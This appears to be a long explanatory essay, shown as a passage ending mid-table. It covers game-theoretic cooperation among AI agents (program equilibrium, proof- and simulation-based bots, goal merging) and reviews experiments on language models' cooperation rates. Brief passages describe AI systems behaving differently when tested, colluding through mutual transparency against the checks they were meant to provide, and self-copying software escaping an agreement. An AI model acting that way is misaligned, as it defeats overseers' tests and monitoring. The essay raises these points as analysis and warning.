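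The main objection to Gauthier is that a good reason to have a disposition is not always a good reason to act on it. Once Ben has taken Anna for a constrained maximiser and cooperated, she still gains 2 points by defecting. She would do best to look constrained without being so. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that it can be rational to make oneself irrational in some respect, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. Gauthier can reply that faking constraint is difficult, but then his argument depends mostly on agents being able to see each other's dispositions.

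I think the objection is weaker for a fixed program, which doesn't reconsider when it is time to act. The objection applies fully if the agent can revise its plans, or if its owner can replace the program after the other side has inspected it.

### Playing against a copy

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two sufficiently similar reasoners should cooperate even in a one-shot game, an idea he called "superrationality". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version of the argument by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students given the same sum. Both will get the same answer, so Anna can rule out the outcomes in which she and Ben choose differently. That leaves 3 points each or 1 point each, so she should cooperate.

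He tried it on 20 friends. Each made a single choice, which was played against everyone else's for the standard payoffs in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, although universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57. Evidently, either his friends were not similar enough for the argument to apply or they didn't accept it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works even for perfect copies. According to causal decision theory, Anna should consider only what her choice causes. Her choice doesn't cause Ben's, so defecting still earns her more whatever he does. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Learning that she had cooperated would be evidence that Ben had too, so she should cooperate.

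Causal theorists object that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Quitting might then be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't reduce their risk of cancer. Evidential theorists can point out that when agents play against copies of themselves, those who follow evidential theory get 3 points, while those who follow causal theory get 1.

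On the evidential view, cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose Anna thinks Ben's move will match hers with probability *m*, whichever move she makes. Cooperating then earns her 3*m* on average, and defecting earns her *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*. Cooperating is better when *m* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Two strangers who each choose by tossing a coin match only half the time, so an evidential reasoner who expected that match rate would defect.

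People seldom deal with anyone so similar to themselves, but software agents often do. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that running several copies of one program is normal. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that different people may use copies of the same agent to act for them. However, those copies would have different instructions and histories, and either difference could lower the chance of a match below 5/7.

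It is also unclear how to build an agent that reasons evidentially. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, one common type of reward-trained agent behaves more like a causal reasoner, while some other learning methods lead to evidential behaviour.

A designer who controls both copies can avoid the dispute. The designer's choice of a single program for both players *causes* both moves, so even a causal decision theorist would choose a program that cooperates with its copy. When Anna and Ben have separate designers, each designer needs some assurance about what the other has built.

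### Programs that read each other's code

Software can offer that assurance in a way that people can't. Suppose Anna and Ben each submit a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither owner could earn more by submitting a different one. Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee explored the idea separately in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed it under its present name in 2004.

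All of them found the same simple solution, a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, each earns 3 points. If Anna switches to anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a one-shot game between selfish owners, and showing this doesn't require settling the argument about decision theory.

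The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. Oesterheld explains in the AXRP interview that an extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. Writing "if different, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of the equivalent rule in the opposite order would have the same effect. Owners who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but those who build complex systems independently will almost never write the same one.

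Looser checks of the text are easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

#### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program that looks at what the other program will do and not at how its author wrote it:

1. Search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with this one.
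2. If the search finds a proof, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it. But it isn't obvious what happens when the program meets a copy of itself, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

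A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. Take any statement P. If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* applies the theorem in a few lines, and the derivation goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".
2. The program's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P. The system can therefore prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.
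3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The argument also works for two differently written versions of the program, even in different programming languages. An unlimited search for proofs might never finish, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

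Proving things about real AI systems is much harder. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Searching for proofs is impractical even for small programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what such programs would do by reasoning about them, without running the searches.

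Small changes in the rule can also have surprising effects. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting. When it plays against the program that requires proof of cooperation, it cooperates and the other program defects.

Barasz and colleagues saw a different flaw in the original program. It cooperates with unconditional cooperators when it could exploit them. Before cooperating, their "PrudentBot" also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5 points, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. This improves on the original program only if the aim is to earn more points.

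#### Cooperating after a simulation

Running the other program is simpler than proving something about it. The difficulty is that if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way out:

1. With a small probability, such as 1%, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its move.

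When two of these programs meet, Anna's simulates Ben's, which simulates Anna's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends, after 99 simulations on average. Each program above then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. Oesterheld compares the rule to tit for tat, which also begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, except that here the "previous round" takes place inside a simulation.

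The small chance of unconditional cooperation leaves some room for exploitation. If the chance is 1%, a program that always defects earns 1.04 points on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. If the chance were 50%, a program that cooperated at random half the time would average 3.125 points, and owners would have a reason to switch to it. With the standard payoffs, the chance must be no higher than 1/3 to remove this incentive. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5.

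The same paper shows that the simulating program and the proof-based programs cooperate with one another, although their designers took very different approaches. PrudentBot joins in as long as its test allows for the small chance of unconditional cooperation. The program that looks for an exact copy remains isolated. With a 1% chance and the standard payoffs, each program on the left earns these averages against the programs along the top:

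| | Exact copy | Proof | PrudentBot | Simulation | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 5 | 1 |
| **Proof** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Simulation** | 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |

Simulation works even when nobody understands the other program, so it is better suited to neural networks. But it can be slow, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes, and it breaks down in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

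Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the explosion but makes it harder to assign blame. If Ben's program defects, Anna's can't determine whether it is exploiting the group or punishing a third player who defected first. Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem by having each program set at the start how many levels deep the simulation will go. When all the programs also share random numbers, they can sustain cooperation in a much wider range of games, including ones with many players.

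#### What visible code cannot guarantee

Visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither owner gains by changing only their own program. They also prove that if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other player observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

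Testing an AI system from outside can fail because a system that can tell when it is being tested could cooperate then and defect in real interactions. Inspecting a published program would also fail if the owner ran a different one.

Duclaux and colleagues also examined which equilibrium a population would reach. They simulated mixtures of programs in which those with above-average earnings became more common. With eight programs, every population they tried ended in full cooperation, and with ten, 97.5% did. When they gave the programs only partial information about each other, more information generally led to more cooperation. These results depend on which programs were included, and one of them was the program that cooperates on proof. Duclaux and colleagues see the findings partly as a warning, because AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

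### Language models that write and read code

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, released in 2025, did best. It was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also scrambled all the other names.

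This is encouraging for Gauthier's argument. If a model was wrong 12% of the time in each direction, two constrained maximisers would recognise each other about 77% of the time, and defectors would fool them 12% of the time. The ratio between these rates is above 6, and 2.5 would be enough in an evenly divided population. But those 239 strategies were not written to mislead a reader, and the error rate could be much higher against programs designed to look cooperative.

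In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, write programs that played against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent read its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two programs then played ten rounds.

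All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type. The other two exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. They relied less on inspecting the opponent's code during play and more on the opponent's past behavior. So the cooperation may be due more to repeated play than to the programs' ability to read each other's code.

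The researchers then calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely. The same model with the same access to code therefore led to different outcomes, depending on its instructions and the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reward failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

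### Merging goals

A more radical proposal is to remove the conflict altogether. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, has argued that AI systems will probably be able to coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging into a single agent. If two systems each had a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how strongly the system prefers it, the merged agent would maximize a weighted average of the two functions.

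In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gave Anna's and Ben's points equal weight would compare totals of 6 if both sides cooperated, 5 if only one did and 2 if neither did. It would choose mutual cooperation, and neither part of it would have a reason to cheat. Dai concludes that such systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also expects designers to explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has, and to favour those that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage.

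However, if Anna's points had more than 60% of the weight, the merged agent would do better by its own standard when her side defected and Ben's cooperated. Ben would have no reason to accept this in a single game, but a merger would cover many unforeseeable future decisions. The two systems would therefore have to bargain over the weights, and bargaining is one reason people find it hard to cooperate. A merged agent might also neglect one of its two goals if the other turned out to be much easier to achieve.

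Critics reply that neural networks don't contain a utility function that anyone can read off and average. Any goals a network has may be spread through it and entangled with everything else it has learned. Dai answers that the systems might only need to isolate the relevant parts of their networks, without writing the goals down as a formula. If that fails, they could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. Both answers depend on AI systems understanding networks far better than people do now.

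Another reply is that breaking an agreement may be easier for software than for people. People have bodies, so they can't easily hide from the police or a cheated partner. A program that can copy itself to another computer might take its share of a deal and disappear. Agents that agreed to merge would then need a way to enforce the agreement until the merger was complete, since each would prefer the other to hand over its resources first.

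Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a possible remedy called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options and check that the other has done so before going further. Disarmament can't always reach a good outcome, and it works only if each side can verify what the other has given up. Two systems that copy themselves freely would have to prove that no other copy had kept the old goals.

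## Experiments with language models: how often they cooperate, compared with people

Since 2023, researchers have tested how language models play these games. They usually send a model a prompt that explains the rules and payoffs, ask it for a choice, and repeat this many times. Models pick their words partly at random, so the answers vary. A cooperation rate of 65% means that one model cooperated in 65 of 100 runs. A human rate comes from many people, some of whom cooperate often and others hardly ever.

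### Models from 2023 and early 2024

*Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) made one of the first direct comparisons. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cooperated in about 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments. It also divided money more evenly than people do in the dictator game, where one player splits a sum and the other has no say. Brookins and DeBacker ran these games in June 2023, on a model that is now several generations old.

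In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. The models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving of opponents that defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

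Forgiving defections lowered the models' scores because the opponents' moves didn't depend on what the model did. Under the standard payoffs, a player whose opponent defects in 20% of rounds regardless earns an average of 2.4 points a round by cooperating and 4.2 by defecting. So the experiment shows how generous the models were, but they had no chance to get a partner to cooperate more.

Results for GPT-4, also from 2023, were mixed. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated a Japanese experiment in which 162 students played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for 100, 200 or 400 yen and cooperated less as the stakes rose. GPT-4 cooperated less than the students, and its rate was about the same at every stake. But *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* reports that a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, cooperated more than people in a game where one player moves first and the other responds.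 The model also expected people to cooperate more than they do.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models of that period did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but badly in coordination games, including the "Battle of the Sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

### Cooperating with anyone

A high average can hide the fact that a model pays no attention to its partner. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models, which anyone can download and run. Their paper is from October 2026, but most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Each model played 100 rounds with the same partner, and another 100 in which the prompt told it that its partner would keep changing. The payoffs were the standard ones, except that defecting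 on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. Gao and Raffo took the human figures from a 2022 experiment with the same payoffs. These are some of the cooperation rates:

| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both versions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when its partners changed.

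People had a good reason to cooperate less, since cooperating earns little from a partner they won't meet again. None of the models reduced their cooperation nearly as much, although the prompt asked them to play as a human decision-maker, and Phi cooperated more. Each model played each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Qwen earned 300 points in each version, while people averaged 212 with fixed partners and 157 with changing ones. But Qwen earned that much only because the other player also cooperated every time. If it had joined the people whose partners kept changing, and they had still cooperated 28.5% of the time, Qwen would have earned about 86 points over 100 rounds, while a program that always defected would have earned about 186.

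Skilful cooperation depends on what the partner does, so an agent has to pay attention to its partner. An agent that always cooperates doesn't need to understand the game, so its perfect score is no evidence that it does. Ignoring the partner does no harm among copies of a dependable cooperator, and the people in the experiment would also have earned 300 points each if they had all played like Qwen. But ignoring the partner becomes a problem when such an agent plays with anyone else.

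### What happens when models reason first

The optimistic view's third premise is that an agent will cooperate if it reasons about mutual benefit. Two 2025 studies tested a similar claim by comparing models that answer immediately with models that work through the problem first.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game for four players. The model could contribute all of its 100 points or none, and the game doubled the total contributed. The paper's title comes from the 2012 experiments on quick human decisions, whose main finding later held up poorly.

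Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When they made it write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it cooperated in 33% of trials. In a separate test, asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

In one five-step trial, GPT-4o introduced a selfish goal during its reasoning, although the prompt didn't instruct it to be selfish. The prompt gave the rules and explicitly left everything else uncertain, including which strategies were preferable and whether there would be future interactions. The model clarified its objective, compared the results of contributing and not contributing, and then listed considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest as its final step.

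Li and Shirado next compared four pairs of models, each with one member that reasons before it answers. This table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated in one-shot games:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
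| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude almost always cooperated even with reasoning turned on. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses the same model with reasoning turned on or off. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

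o1 was also less willing to pay to punish others. In one test, a player had taken points from someone else, and the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did this in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished *more* often in this test than their counterparts, so the effect on punishment is less consistent than the effect on cooperation.

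Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. They ran 100 trials of each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740.

In groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 somewhat more, until the group's overall cooperation rate settled below 50%. o1's increase shows that it responded to what the others did rather than always defecting. o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these mixed groups by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

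In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to stop free-riders. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. It then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the first group also received 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. If everyone joined that group and contributed everything, each agent would finish the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if everyone joined but nobody contributed.

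The researchers ran the models between January and March 2025 and counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
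| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models are those whose names begin with "o". In the o1-mini groups, contributions fell over time until they collapsed. The o1-mini agents chose the group with rewards and punishments only 28% of the time, while Llama 3.3 chose it more than 99% of the time. The people in the 2006 experiment also moved towards that group, but they relied mostly on punishment, whereas the models relied mostly on rewards.

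The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is too strong for some of these results. o3-mini's average contributions rose as it reasoned more. At the highest reasoning setting, agents split into large contributors and free-riders and earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Because of the cost, that figure and the results for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

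Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the agents to justify their choices. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama agent wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". With all seven agents in one group, each token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent who gives it, so the Llama agent's claim is false unless the others respond, for example with rewards, which it also mentioned. Older models may sometimes cooperate because of this kind of mistake. If so, better reasoning would reduce cooperation by correcting it.

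These studies are strong evidence against the third premise in its simple form. The reasoning models could work out that everyone would gain if all contributed, and many still kept their points. Game theory predicts this for a selfish player in a one-shot game. The failures in repeated games are stronger evidence against the premise, because those agents could have gained by establishing cooperation and didn't manage it.

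But the studies don't show that reasoning makes models selfish in general. Neither study gave the models an explicit goal, so each model had to settle on one. o1 seems to have usually treated maximising its own points as the goal, while Claude 3.7 kept contributing after reasoning about the problem. Li and Shirado's untested guess is that training with human feedback makes models generous by default, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from zero-sum games such as poker.

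### Newer models

More recent results weaken the case that reasoning is the deciding factor. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth.

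Rates also changed between generations, and not always in the same direction:

- **OpenAI:** Among the smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.
- **Google:** Cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.
- **Anthropic:** The four largest models were all between 69.0% and 71.5%, while the two cheaper Haiku models were at about 39% and 40%.

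Someone who replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would therefore have an agent that defects nearly twice as often. (Affonso puts the increase at 33 times, but the rates in the paper don't support that.)

The averages also don't show how differently models behave at the end of a game. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, players knew the game had ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 56.9% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro began at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and never cooperated in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. A partner who relied on Gemini's average of 56.2% would greatly overestimate its cooperation in the last round, when nobody can retaliate.

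Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The decline over ten rounds is also hard to interpret, because some of their partners defected often and part of the decline could be retaliation. Even so, cooperation in a known final round is hard to explain as a strategy for keeping the partner's goodwill.

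The choice of model also mattered greatly in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* by Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026). In June 2026 they ran 20-round public goods games among five copies of each model, and told the agents to maximise their own earnings. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. Without communication or punishment, these were the results:

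| Model | Rounds with any contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the top scores overstate how much the models gave. Claude had a perfect cooperation rate while giving half of its tokens. Each copy finished a round with 26 tokens on average, compared with 32 if all had contributed fully and 20 if none had contributed. When the agents could send public messages, Claude contributed all 20 tokens. Its generosity without messages is still surprising, because other experiments have found near-universal defection among recent models told to maximise their own points.

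The newest comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking the larger share. The first three models tested were older ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), and all three cooperated more with generous partners, whereas most of the small models that Gao and Raffo tested did not clearly respond to their partner's behaviour.

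The researchers then tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and found that these reasoning models relied even more heavily on the partner's strategy and reputation. They also gave both generations a "harmony game", in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, so a selfish player who understands the rules has no reason to defect. The older models sometimes defected anyway, but the newer ones almost always cooperated, so confusion about the payoffs is less likely to explain the newer models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected, much as Affonso found.

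These results suggest that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives and to their partners. This sensitivity can support cooperation in a long game with a generous partner, but also lead to defection in the final round.

Copies of one model can differ much less than people do in how often they cooperate. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a network of 625 players, each playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with four neighbours, and compared them with people in the same arrangement. The researchers tested nine open models and chose Llama 4 for closer study because its average cooperation rate was closest to people's. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds and Llama 4 agents in 29.1%, but the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for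 Llama 4 agents.

In a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, Llama 4 agents varied almost as much as people did. Uniformity makes a population of agents more predictable, but it is an advantage only if the model cooperates well, which GPT-5 Nano does not.

### Why the rates are hard to interpret

The same model can look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, where cooperation should be easier to sustain. The wording of the prompts might explain the difference. Li and Shirado's prompt offered a choice between giving points to a partner and keeping them "for yourself", while Affonso's listed payoffs for options labelled with arbitrary letters. Defecting partners can't explain the low rate in Affonso's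 games, because Gemini cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in every round, including the first.

Smaller changes can also affect how often models cooperate. When Polachek and colleagues presented three games in one prompt, all the models cooperated most in whichever game came first and least in the last, regardless of the stakes. A slight rewording also had a large effect on GPT-3.5, the model in Brookins and DeBacker's comparison. Even under apparently identical conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of rounds in one of Seyedin and colleagues' experiments and in 55.5% in another. They ran five trials per condition and did not report how much the results varied between trials.

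Another difficulty is that models are trained on text about these games, including textbooks, exam answers and articles that give the solution to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models reproduce the standard solutions from this material, while people have to work them out with limited mental resources. This argument predicts defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which fits the results for o1 but not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Those two models may have learned something else from their training, such as that people ought to cooperate. Either way, a model's answer to a famous puzzle may be a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar conflict. Gao and Raffo disguised the game by calling the two choices blue and yellow, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs.

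The models also play without real stakes. A model that gives away 100 points loses nothing it could have spent, and only the prompt gives it a reason to care about points. People in laboratories usually play for small sums, which is also a weak test, but they keep the money. The lack of real stakes could bias the results toward cooperation, because generosity requires no sacrifice, or against it, by encouraging a model to treat the game as a logic problem.

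Many of the human figures come from older experiments with different rules. Affonso compares models in repeated games with a human average of about 37% cooperation from one-shot games. Dreber and colleagues found that human rates in repeated games also depend heavily on the payoffs. The October 2026 study of reputation and emotion avoids much of this problem, because its design and instructions follow an earlier experiment on people. When the researchers analysed the three older models together with those people, Claude 3.5 cooperated most, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o least, at 42.9%, with people apparently somewhere in between.

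## Experiments on objectives: what changes when the agent's goal changes

When Li and Shirado left the goal open, o1 usually played for its own points and Claude 3.7 kept contributing. Critics of the optimistic view would expect goals to make this kind of difference. They argue that an agent cooperates only as far as cooperating serves its objective, so removing emotion makes no difference unless it also changes the objective.

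The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose an agent maximises its own points plus a fraction *a* of its partner's points. With the standard payoffs:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if *a* is more than 2/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so the agent cooperates if *a* is more than 1/4.

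An agent with *a* at 0 always defects, and one with *a* above 2/3 always cooperates. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. This is because it loses 1 point by helping a defector and gives the partner 4, while it loses 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator and gives the partner only 3.

### Two agents with almost the same goal

The calculation might suggest that an agent with enough concern for others will cooperate reliably. The shared-service game that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, which game theorists know as the Traveler's Dilemma, is a counterexample. Each agent earns the lower of the two quality levels, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 for a tie. If both start at 7, the highest level, and take turns making the most profitable change, this happens:

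| Change | Levels (A, B) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B drops to 6 | 7, 6 | 6 | 10 |
| A drops to 5 | 5, 6 | 9 | 5 |
| B drops to 4 | 5, 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A drops to 3 | 3, 4 | 7 | 3 |
| B drops to 2 | 3, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A drops to 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B drops to 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A drops to 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

If its partner is at level *k*, an agent earns *k* + 2 by matching and *k* + 3 by going one level lower, because it loses 1 point from the worse service but gains 2 from the bonus. The undercutting stops only at 0, where neither agent can go lower.

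A smaller bonus doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, an agent that dropped from 7 to 6 would get 7 points instead of 7.5, so both would stay at 7. But if the agents could choose quality in steps of a tenth, an agent that dropped one step would lose 0.1 points and gain 0.5, and the collapse would return. The agents' goals can therefore be arbitrarily close to the public's and still lead to the collapse.

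Removing the bonus would make top quality an equilibrium. Zero quality would also remain one, because neither agent could improve the service alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the same game could arise between agents that each serve their own users perfectly, if the two groups of users want slightly different things.

### What one added sentence does

Experiments on language models can test the objection more directly by changing the goal while keeping the model and the game the same. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

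For most of the study, the researchers didn't run whole games. They described the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the model for its next move. This gives five decisions, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They put each decision to each model 50 times, with the standard payoffs and with the options labelled L and R. The basic prompt defined the final reward as the total number of points over all rounds and added no other goal. These are the numbers of cooperative answers out of 50:

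| Situation | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Partner exploited the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Model exploited its partner | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
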